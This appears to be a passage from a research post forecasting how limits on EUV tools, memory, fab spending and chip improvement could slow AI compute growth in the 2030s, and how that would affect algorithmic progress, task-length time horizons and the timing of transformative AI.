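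DRAM supply will grow slowly. ASML reports that DRAM makers plan several very large fabs, which will open in phases over the coming years. Around 2030 they may also start stacking memory cells in layers, as flash makers do. Stacking would produce many more bits per EUV pass, but DRAM makers would first have to replace much of their fab equipment.

### Going back to older nodes

If EUV machines run short, AI companies could order 7-nanometre chips instead. Fabs can make these with multiple exposures on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, as Chinese fabs do.

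The podcast host interviewing Patel argued that making AI chips on older 7-nanometre lines might not sacrifice much performance. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the Blackwell-generation B100 does a little over 1,000 trillion. Some of that threefold gain came from better design, which Nvidia could also use in a new 7-nanometre chip. If a 7-nanometre wafer provided half as much computing power as a newer one, the world's existing 7-nanometre capacity could add a lot of AI compute.

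Patel replied that peak speed greatly understates the loss. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves at tens of terabytes per second or more within a chip, about one terabyte per second between neighbouring chips, and only about 0.1 terabytes per second between racks. A chip with fewer transistors does less of the work itself, so more data has to move over the slower links between chips and racks. When DeepSeek's model and Kimi K2.5 generate 100 tokens per second, Blackwell performs about 20 times as well as the H100's generation, although its peak speed is only two or three times as high.

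That example doesn't quite support his point. Blackwell and the H100 belong to the same 5-nanometre family, so the 20-fold gap comes from design, memory and networking. A new 7-nanometre chip could copy some of those improvements, as Patel accepts, though he doesn't think it could copy all of them. Putting more dies in one package also helps, as Huawei has done with its Ascend chips. But Nvidia can do the same with 3-nanometre dies, so the gap between the nodes would remain.

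The extra electricity is harder to avoid. If each of the two steps from 7 to 3 nanometres cut power by 30 percent, a 7-nanometre chip would use about twice as much energy as a 3-nanometre chip for the same work. It would also need just as much memory, so moving all the logic to DUV would not ease the DRAM shortage, though it would save a little over half of the EUV passes in Patel's calculation. New 7-nanometre fabs would need cleanrooms and DUV machines too, and ASML can make only about 130 advanced DUV machines in 2026.

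Older nodes could therefore add some capacity, but they would not remove the limit. Patel thinks companies might use them if computing became valuable enough. Buyers already pay more for old chips than he would expect if supply were ample. Some AI labs have rented H100s for two or three years at up to $2.40 an hour, though the chips cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years.

### People

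Every other kind of expansion requires skilled workers. Fab technicians can learn much of their job in a year or two, but the specialists who make EUV optics take much longer to replace. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on these optics. An earlier essay, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), argued that moderately large orders have to wait for TSMC to build fabs, which it estimated would take three to five years. It argued that the very largest orders have to wait for the world to train more engineers and technicians and to build the factories that make the tools.

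Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), studied how much manufacturing could grow over the next decade and also found that people are the bottleneck. They concluded that expanding production alone is unlikely to give the world more than 10³⁶ FLOP of cumulative compute by 2034. They saw this as evidence against some scenarios in which AI soon transforms the world.

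10³⁶ operations is an extremely loose limit on chip production. An H100 running at full speed does about 3 × 10²² 16-bit operations a year. A billion of them, or about five years of output at Patel's 200 gigawatts a year, would need more than 30,000 years to do 10³⁶. Chips 100 times faster would still need more than 300 years. The finding rules out explosive growth in chip production, but it gives almost no evidence about whether growth will slow around 2030. Negele and colleagues found that production could plausibly grow a lot.

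### Longer waits for larger projects

Expansion also slows because larger projects take longer. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time, the time between planning a new AI model and releasing it. At each scale, a different step takes the most time:

| What the company has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
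| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a fab significantly upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge fab built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These waits slow growth if investors want to see results before they pay for the next step. Epoch AI thinks investors will want this, because a thousandfold expansion costs too much to risk all at once. It estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

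A simple version of the calculation gives nearly the same delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little over five increases of 2.2-fold. If the first increase takes a year, and each later one takes an extra year for every tenfold growth already achieved, the total is about ten years instead of five.

Epoch AI pointed out several weaknesses in the argument. Investors might learn to judge a model's economic value from tests, without waiting for its release. Companies can shorten the waits, for example by applying for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay to speed everything up. The effect per tenfold increase could be half as large as estimated, or it could be larger than estimated because Epoch AI left out the time needed to train workers.

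So far, companies have not waited for results, though the argument predicts they would. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, from about 0.6 to 2 gigawatts, and Patel expected it to at least triple again in 2026, to 6 gigawatts or more. Both increases are faster than the trend Epoch AI started from. Chipmakers that ask for EUV machines for 2030 are also committing themselves long before anyone knows what AI will earn in 2028. When companies start new projects before earlier ones finish, longer lead times delay the first results but don't necessarily slow growth afterwards.

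The argument may still apply later in the decade. Much of the growth up to 2026 came from moving existing fab capacity from phones and PCs to AI, which is quick. The long waits in the lower half of the table have only begun to affect growth that needs new fabs and new buildings at Zeiss. If investors lose confidence during one of these waits, companies can still cancel the next step.

### Could AI speed up the building of fabs?

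More capable AI might remove some of these delays by planning construction, designing equipment, finding the causes of defects and training technicians. Epoch AI also mentions robots that speed up building work, though it calls this very speculative.

The opposing argument is that engineers spend much of the time waiting for physical processes. A wafer can take months to pass through a fab, and engineers learn how to raise the yield by running real wafers and studying what went wrong. They can't simulate the process reliably, because a small change in one step can cause a defect hundreds of steps later. Concrete also has to harden, Zeiss has to polish and measure its mirrors, and machines have to run for weeks before some faults appear.

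Suppose a new fab takes 4.5 years from decision to full output, and a quarter of that is planning, design and analysis that can't overlap with other work. AI that did this work ten times as fast would cut the total to about 3.5 years, and AI that did it instantly would cut the total to about 3.4 years. To save much more, AI would have to reduce the number of physical trials or speed them up.

People disagree mainly about how many trials AI could save. If better process models let engineers get a new line working with two rounds of test wafers instead of ten, the savings would be large. But if most defects come from causes that no sensor records, even a very capable AI would need almost as many wafers as human engineers do. Negele's *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* examines a related stage, from finished chip design to mass production on an existing node.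 The length of this stage affects how soon better AI can lead to better chips, which in turn can run better AI.

AI would probably help sooner by getting more out of existing fabs. If it raised the yield of large dies from 60 to 80 percent, chipmakers would get a third more working chips from the same number of wafers, without another EUV machine or cleanroom. It could also help them run their machines faster or use fewer exposures. These gains could arrive within months on existing production lines, but they would soon run out. Large increases in output would still depend on new machines, and most of any that ASML adds to its plans now would start making chips in 2029 or later.

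## What flat fab spending would do to the growth of AI compute

If fab spending stopped growing in 2030, AI compute would probably keep growing through the 2030s, by roughly a quarter to a third a year. That is far slower than now, when new AI compute more than doubles every year. But much of the slowdown would happen even if fab spending kept rising, because AI companies are running out of wafers to take from phones and PCs.

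### How fast AI compute is growing now

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which used data from 2022 onward, was 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It was higher because it included the rush for H100s in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the evidence for this was not statistically significant. Any slowdown may also have been a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its Rubin chips.

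By the end of 2025 companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because data centres need time to install them. About 16 million were in service if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

The largest training runs have grown faster than the industry, at about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Grunewald and Phenicie cite an analysis that attributes about 40 percent of the growth in training compute to more chips, 33 percent to longer training and 27 percent to better chips. For fivefold annual growth, those shares correspond to factors of about 1.9, 1.7 and 1.5. Epoch AI separately estimates that training time has grown more slowly, at 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that this growth will end around 2027, because training for more than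 about nine months rarely makes economic sense. Without growth in training time, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

Leading AI companies have also been getting a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

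### More wafers, a larger share and better chips

New AI compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025. This growth came from three factors multiplied together: wafer output grew about 1.5-fold, AI's share of the wafers 1.4-fold and computing power per unit of wafer area 1.25-fold. On a logarithmic scale, wafer output accounts for about 41 percent of the growth, AI's share of wafers for 34 percent and computing power per unit of area for 25 percent.

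Wafers are a better unit than chips for working out what fabs have to supply, and counting chips gives a very different impression. The designers in Epoch AI's sales data shipped about 7.7 million AI chips in the first three quarters of 2025, only 1.3 times as many as a year earlier. The average chip was 2.2 times as fast, but much of that gain came from putting more silicon into each chip, as Nvidia did when it gave Blackwell two large dies. A chip with twice the silicon uses twice the wafer area.

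AI's share of wafers can rise only until AI takes all of them. The share was 10 to 12 percent in 2025, and if it kept growing 1.4-fold a year, it would reach 80 percent around 2031. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take 86 percent of the wafers on TSMC's 3-nanometre node as early as 2027. Taking the rest would give AI only 16 percent more wafers on that node. They also calculated that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 to AI would yield about 700,000 extra Rubin chips. Nvidia sold about three times that many Blackwell chips in the first three quarters of 2025.

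Had AI's share stayed constant in 2025, new compute would have grown about 1.9-fold instead of 2.7-fold. The 1.5-fold growth in wafers will also be hard to repeat. SEMI forecast that capacity at 7 nanometres and below would grow by about 14 percent a year, so some of the 2025 jump probably came from filling and converting existing lines. If wafers grew by 14 percent a year and chips kept improving at the same rate, new compute would grow by about 43 percent a year, even while fab spending was still rising.

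The largest AI companies also can't keep expanding their compute faster than the world's total indefinitely. Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which two companies start with a combined 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80 percent of the total within five years, and after that they could grow no faster than the world's chip supply.

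### When a plateau would reach chip output

A fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. If, in 2030, companies stopped increasing the value of the projects they approve, the change would start to affect wafer output between 2033 and 2035. Upgrades to existing fabs take only about two years, most of which Epoch AI says is spent waiting for equipment, so fewer upgrades would affect output by 2032.

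Packaging, shipping and installing the chips adds another five to ten months.

The delay is shorter if a plateau begins in equipment sales, the measure SEMI forecasts, because chipmakers buy tools late in a project. If equipment sales were flat in 2030, companies would have stopped expanding their plans a year or two earlier, and this would affect chip output around 2032.

All of this assumes that AI companies will still buy every chip the fabs can make. If fab spending levels off because those companies have run out of money, they will also order fewer chips, and existing fabs will stand partly idle. Growth in AI compute would then slow within months.

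### A model of the 2030s

A small model can show how much difference fab spending would make if demand held up. It uses these inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| New AI compute up to 2030 | doubles every year |
| AI's share of leading-edge wafers after 2030 | constant |
| Growth of wafer output up to 2033, from projects approved by 2029 | 15% a year |
| Time from approval to output | 4 years |
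| Capacity that needs replacing each year | 5% |
| Rise in the cost of new capacity, after inflation | 5% a year |
| Rise in FLOP/s per unit of wafer area | 20% a year |
| Life of an AI chip | 5 years |

The figures for replacement and for the cost of new capacity are illustrative. IBS's estimates for 3- and 2-nanometre fabs imply that costs rise by about 12 percent a year before inflation, but that applies only to the newest node. Each year's wafer output is then

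*wafers = 95% of last year's wafers + capacity bought four years earlier*

Suppose wafer output in 2030 is 100 units. The 2029 budget pays for 26 units of capacity that start producing in 2033. About 7 of them replace old equipment, so output rises by 20, after rounding. The same budget in 2030 buys only 25 units, because capacity has become more expensive, and nearly 8 of those are replacements. By 2040 it buys 19 units, of which more than 11 are replacements, and output rises by only 7. So flat spending still adds capacity every year, but less each time, and to a larger base.

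The table compares three cases, in which spending on new projects from 2030 grows by 10 percent a year, stays flat, or falls by 10 percent a year. It shows installed compute as a multiple of its 2030 level.

| Year | Wafer output if spending is flat | Growth of new AI compute if spending is flat | Installed compute, growing spending | Installed compute, flat spending | Installed compute, falling spending |
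|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2031 | 115 | 38% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2032 | 132 | 38% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2033 | 152 | 38% | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 2034 | 170 | 34% | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 2035 | 185 | 31% | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| 2036 | 199 | 29% | 9.9 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| 2037 | 211 | 27% | 13.3 | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| 2038 | 221 | 26% | 17.6 | 16.1 | 14.8 |
| 2039 | 229 | 25% | 23.2 | 20.3 | 18.2 |
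| 2040 | 237 | 24% | 30.3 | 25.5 | 22.1 |

The three paths end up close together. Ten years after spending levels off, the world has only about 16 percent less AI compute than if spending had kept growing by 10 percent a year. The gap is small because the delay makes the first four years identical and existing fabs keep producing. If spending instead falls by 30 percent and then grows by 15 percent a year, installed compute is never more than 5 percent below the flat path and matches it by 2040.

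The biggest drop in growth comes in 2031, when AI's share of wafers stops rising, three years before the spending plateau affects the fabs. The drop is so abrupt only because the model holds growth at 100 percent until then. In practice, growth would probably slow over several years, starting before 2030.

If fab spending stayed flat, wafer output would be growing by only 3 percent a year by 2040, and nearly all the growth in new compute would come from better chips. Wafer output would peak around 2047, when replacing old tools would use up the whole budget.

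Chip retirement, which hardly affects the total now, would also start to matter. In the model, retired chips offset 3 percent of new compute in 2030, 22 percent in 2035 and 31 percent in 2040. Companies would have good reason to keep old chips longer once new ones improved more slowly. Keeping them for seven years would raise installed compute in 2040 by 16 percent. Developers of the largest models would gain less from keeping old chips. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

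### Nesov's argument from funding

*Slowdown After 2028* starts from what AI companies can pay for rather than what fabs can make. Nesov compared the systems used to train the largest models. The speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic, and the 2028 row extends the trend.

| Year | Training system | Total FLOP/s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7 × 10¹⁸ | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
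| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |

Computing speed grew about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Between 2024 and 2026, the cost of a system rose 2.35-fold a year, while computing power per dollar rose about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov thought a $140 billion system in 2028 was borderline plausible. On that trend, a system in 2030 would cost $770 billion, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more capable by then.

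When spending stops growing, compute grows only through the 1.4-fold annual improvement in price-performance. Growing 3.55-fold a year, training systems would become about 2,000 times as fast from 2022 to 2028. Another 2,000-fold increase at 1.4-fold a year would take more than 22 years, until around 2050.

The date depends heavily on how fast price-performance improves. If it kept improving by 49 percent a year, as it has since 2023, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 19 years and arrive in 2047. If it doubled every 2.5 years, the rate Epoch AI gives for the period since the early 2010s, the increase would take 27 years.

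Nesov's view of funding has held up fairly well, though the limit may be somewhat higher than he thought. The hyperscalers plan to spend $1 trillion in 2027, so one company could probably afford a $140 billion system in 2028. But Epoch AI calculates that once the leading AI companies use most of the world's AI compute, they can keep quadrupling theirs only if the industry's capital spending more than doubles every year. Spending would then have to grow from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030, which is possible only if AI has dramatically sped up economic growth by then.

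### The argument from chip supply

One reader replied that it was better to count silicon than money, since prices include things like Nvidia's profits. For the next three years, the reader estimated yearly growth of 1.35-fold in computing power per unit of chip area, 1.65-fold in chip production and 1.5-fold in the share of chips used for one training run. Multiplied together, these give about 3.4-fold a year, close to Nesov's figure. Later, the reader expected the share to stop growing, production to grow 1.3-fold a year and computing power per unit of chip area to grow 1.2-fold, for a total of about 1.56-fold a year.

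Nesov first answered that profit margins couldn't explain much of the difference. He put the full cost of a large H100 system at about $49,000 per chip. Even if 90 percent of the server price were profit and all of it disappeared, the system's cost would fall by only 62 percent, and what was projected for 2050 would arrive less than three years earlier. He also doubted that wafers would get cheaper, because they are becoming more complicated to make.

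Nesov then reconsidered the assumption that funding would stay flat for two decades. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later hyperscalers could spend about $80 billion a year, three or four times as much. If AI companies' budgets also tripled by 2050, and one training system used two years of spending, it could cost $840 billion instead of $140 billion. The extra money is worth about five years of progress in price-performance, so Nesov moved the date to about 2045. That matches the reader's figure of 1.56-fold a year almost exactly. But he expected spending to fall painfully in the early 2030s and then grow again from a lower level. He also stressed that all this assumed no transformative advance in AI before 2045, and he didn't particularly expect that assumption to hold.

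The reader's figure is too high if fab spending is flat. Wafer production would have to grow 1.3-fold a year for two decades, about twice the rate that SEMI forecast for leading-edge capacity during the current boom. In the model above, new AI compute grows about 1.28-fold a year between 2033 and 2040 if spending is flat.

| Rate | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
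| Largest training runs since 2020 | 5× | 5 months | 5 years |
| Nesov's training systems, 2022–26 | 3.55× | 7 months | 6 years |
| New AI compute since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 8 years |
| The reader's estimate from chip supply | 1.56× | 19 months | 17 years |
| Nesov's estimate with flat funding | 1.4× | 25 months | 23 years |
| The model with flat fab spending, 2033–40 | 1.28× | 34 months | 31 years |

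### Would chips keep improving?

The slower growth rates all assume that chips keep improving, and that assumption matters more than the path of fab spending. If fab spending stayed flat but the yearly gain in FLOP/s per unit of wafer area fell from 20 to 5 percent in 2034, installed compute in 2040 would be half what it would otherwise be. A 10 percent yearly fall in fab spending instead would reduce it much less.

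Another reader objected to Nesov's argument because chip companies pay for research out of their revenue, so if spending on AI chips stops growing, research spending may stop growing too. The reader thought hardware progress might then drop to near zero, because sustaining it has always taken more and more researchers.

The best evidence for that last point is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. It measures the research effort behind Moore's law by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014 that effort grew 18-fold, or about 7 percent a year, while transistor density rose at a steady 35 percent a year. Each researcher was therefore contributing far less than before.

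Their numbers don't imply that progress would stop if research stopped growing, however. They imply that it would slow down gradually:

*growth rate after t years = g ÷ (1 + β × g × t)*

g is the growth rate when research spending levels off, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Research effort had to grow by 7 percent a year to keep density growing by 35 percent a year, so β was about 0.2 (7 ÷ 35). If chips were improving by 20 percent a year when research spending levelled off, then a decade later they would still be improving by about 14 percent a year.

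But β may well be higher now. Density has been growing by only about 7 percent a year, although chipmakers haven't cut back on research. If β is 1, the 20 percent falls to 7 percent after ten years. If research then went flat early enough to affect chips from 2034, it would cut new AI compute in 2040 by 36 percent, compared with 13 percent at the older value of β.

Research spending might also hold up better than fab spending. A chipmaker that stops building fabs has more cash for research, and it has to keep improving its processes to outsell its rivals with its existing cleanrooms. A reply to Nesov's post suggested that phone makers and other customers could pay for enough research to keep transistor density rising. That seems optimistic now that AI accounts for most of TSMC's growth.

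Nesov was less worried because new chip technology takes many years to reach products. The industry has barely begun to see results from the money that AI brought in after 2022, and some should arrive in the 2030s even if budgets have stopped growing by then. He also mentioned experience effects, the tendency of manufacturers' costs to fall by a fixed percentage each time their total past output doubles. These would help modestly. If wafer output grew by 15 percent a year until 2033 and then followed the flat path, total past output would slightly more than double between 2033 and 2040. Even if each doubling cut costs by 20 percent, costs would fall by less than 4 percent a year, not quite enough to offset the 5 percent yearly increase assumed in the model.

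Cutting Nvidia's profit margins would save buyers more, but only once. A third reader expected those margins to mostly disappear, which would make data centres with Nvidia's chips 30 to 60 percent cheaper. That would give buyers 1.4 to 2.5 times as much compute for their money, equal to about one to three years of progress at Nesov's rate of 1.4-fold a year. The savings would help most if compute growth were limited by money. If fabs were already selling everything they made, cheaper chips would not increase the number of wafers, although buyers could use some of the savings to pay TSMC for new capacity.

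### A limit that did not hold

Forecasts of hardware limits can also fail badly, as one in Constantin's 2023 Asterisk article did. She argued that memory would limit the growth of AI compute to 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. Moore's law alone suggested 128-fold growth by 2030, and the trend in the largest AI models suggested 631-fold.

She reasoned that chips' computing speed had grown much faster than the rate at which memory could supply them with data. Over 20 years, peak computing speed had risen 90,000-fold and DRAM bandwidth only 30-fold. The largest models took about six months to train, and she estimated that the chips spent about two and a half of those months moving data to and from memory. If developers were willing to at most double that time, and bandwidth kept growing at its old pace, they would have no use for much more computing power.

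GPT-4, the largest model when she wrote, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI. That is a 25-fold increase in a little over two years, eight times what her limit allowed for 2030. Even the fast trend she doubted would have given only about a ninefold increase by July 2025.

Every AI chip has its own stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a company that buys ten times as many chips also gets ten times the memory bandwidth. The memory on each chip has become faster too. It was therefore a mistake to treat memory bandwidth as if a whole training system had to share it.

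Constantin said that better memory and more efficient software might loosen the limit, in which case she expected 100- to 1,000-fold growth by 2030. That range still looks reasonable, since 100-fold growth from GPT-4 would be only four times the compute of Grok 4. Memory did become a bottleneck for AI two years after her article, but the cause was that manufacturers couldn't produce enough of it, which more fab spending can fix.

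## What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

How much AI progress would slow depends mostly on whether finding better algorithms also takes more and more compute. If it doesn't, cutting the growth of physical compute from 3.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year would slow progress by about a third; if it does, by about two-thirds. AI that does research could make up for the slowdown. It seems to have sped up progress at Anthropic already, but the company's compute was still growing quickly at the time.

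### Training, experiments and use

AI developers use compute to train larger models, run experiments that lead to better algorithms, and run finished models for customers and their own researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent.

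A lab can therefore keep its largest training runs growing for a while after growth in its total compute slows, by giving them a larger share. Epoch AI expects that labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two this way. Suppose a lab starts from OpenAI's 2024 split and its total compute grows 2.2-fold a year. Final training would take 23 percent of the total after one year and 52 percent after two, and in the third year it would need more compute than the lab has. Compute for experiments would grow 1.9-fold in the first year but only 1.4-fold in the second. If the total grew only 1.5-fold a year, the lab could keep this up for just one year, and its compute for experiments would hardly grow.

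A slowdown would therefore probably affect experiments first, because labs have strong reasons to protect the compute for their next big model and their paying customers. Experiments also compete with a newer use of compute, the AI agents that write a lab's code. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to these agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Customers would notice a shortage later, through higher prices or tighter usage limits.

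Larger training runs may be losing some of their value anyway, because developers are running out of text. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a model trained on a $140 billion system could use 1,400 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, had about 240 trillion before 2023, mostly of poor quality. Developers can repeat good text about five times with little loss, but a model that size would need about 14 repetitions. A lack of data may therefore cause some of the slowdown around 2030 that people will blame on chips.

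### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computing. Researchers combine the two sources of progress in one measure:

*effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency*

If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, algorithmic efficiency doubles, and so does effective compute, even with no additional chips. Scores on broad tests of ability have risen by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in compute, so the number of tenfold increases per year is a reasonable measure of the pace of progress.

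Suppose physical compute grows 3.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, a common estimate for the first stage of training. Growth in physical compute then falls to 1.5-fold a year, roughly what the supply of wafers might allow in the early 2030s. The middle column of the table keeps algorithmic progress at threefold a year. The last column assumes that algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as growth in experiment compute.

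| | Before the slowdown | Only chips slow down | Algorithms slow down too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute, per year | 3.5× | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency, per year | 3× | 3× | 1.43× |
| Effective compute, per year | 10.5× | 4.5× | 2.1× |
| Time to grow 1,000-fold | 2.9 years | 4.6 years | 9.1 years |

Measured in tenfold increases, progress falls by 36 percent in the middle column and by 68 percent in the last.

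The threefold figure is very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives estimates between fourfold and eightfold a year, and one of its 95 percent intervals runs from no gain to tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold for all stages of training together. If that estimate is right and algorithms keep improving at that rate, the slowdown in chips would reduce the pace of progress by only 24 percent.

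Algorithmic progress also wouldn't drop to its new rate straight away, because labs would learn to use their existing chips and staff better. One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that if labs stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. The reader also expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

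### A forecast of AI task length

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown would affect the time horizon, a well-known measure of AI ability introduced by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

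Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves according to

*yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

where A is algorithmic efficiency and E is compute for experiments. A positive β means that new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. When E grows at a steady rate, A ends up growing at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiments also keep their shares of a lab's compute, then

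*growth of time horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute*

where e is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens for each 1 percent of extra training compute. Since both the horizon and OpenAI's compute had grown steadily, the model treats e as a constant, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

Models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families provide a test of whether e is constant, because models in the same family share algorithms and differ only in compute. One common slope explained about 91 percent of the variation, or 95 percent after correcting for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. The estimate of e is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon a little under three times as long.

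In a forecast based on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, growth slows from about 2028, and AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the old trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows.

The largest models in the test did slightly worse than the straight line predicts, which could mean that extra compute is starting to help less. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model changed the results only slightly, with halved compute growth cutting the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

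Their most important assumption is that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out the possibility that AI researchers make up for scarce chips. The historical compute figures also involve guesses about which chips OpenAI used, and the horizon data cover a single company.

Progress since 2024 has also been faster than their trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, a horizon of 39 minutes. At tenfold growth a year, month-long tasks would be possible in the first half of 2027. If the doubling time went back to seven months at the end of 2026, they would be possible in the autumn of 2027. Either date falls before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection, so the slowdown wouldn't delay this milestone.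 The model is more useful for later milestones, such as tasks that take a person years.

The faster pace of AI progress also counts against strict proportionality between progress and compute growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. These models work through a problem in many steps before answering, which was mainly a change of method.

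### Are the years before 2030 special?

Some forecasters think transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) will either come by about 2030 or take much longer. *Slowdown After 2028* makes a version of this argument, based on its forecast that repeating this decade's increase in training compute will take about two decades once funding stops growing.

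Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute has the same 10 percent chance of producing transformative AI. If effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year, the yearly chance is about 10 percent. After the slowdown, it falls to about 7 percent if algorithms keep improving at the same pace, and to between 3 and 4 percent if they don't.

But the calculation also shows that a lower chance each year can still add up over a decade. Four years at the fast rate contain about four tenfold increases. The next ten years contain more than three even in the worst case, and more than six if only chips slow down. Someone who finds the argument convincing should therefore still put a good deal of the total probability after 2030, spread over many years.

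The assumption of equal chances is also doubtful. If the crucial step is a new idea, such as a way to learn from as little data as people do, it might come at any time, and more compute would help only by making experiments easier to run. Nesov accepts this, writing that once the fast scaling ends "we are back to unknown unknowns". If the step instead requires a certain amount of compute, far more than will be available in 2030, it is no more likely to come during the years of fast scaling than later.

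The date is also uncertain for two reasons. Fab spending takes time to turn into chip output, so if spending plateaued in 2030, inputs to AI would keep growing well after that. Transforming the economy also takes more than a capable model. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad ones that raise economic output, and progress in narrow abilities doesn't necessarily bring equally fast progress in broad ones.

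### Can AI researchers make up for slower chips?

The argument about 2030 would fail most clearly if AI itself sped up research. In the table's middle column, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow sevenfold a year instead of threefold to bring growth in effective compute back to 10.5-fold a year. Research would have to go about 1.8 times as fast to achieve that. In the last column, where a shortage of experiments has slowed research, it would have to go about 5.5 times as fast as its slowed pace.

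The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. They found that the company's models had improved on tests of well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the report as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

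If that holds up, the offset could be large. The example starts with compute growing 3.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency growing threefold. Doubling the overall pace of progress without faster compute growth would require algorithmic efficiency to grow about 31-fold a year, roughly three times the old rate on a log scale. Research that fast would more than make up for the slowdown in the middle column, but not the one in the last column.

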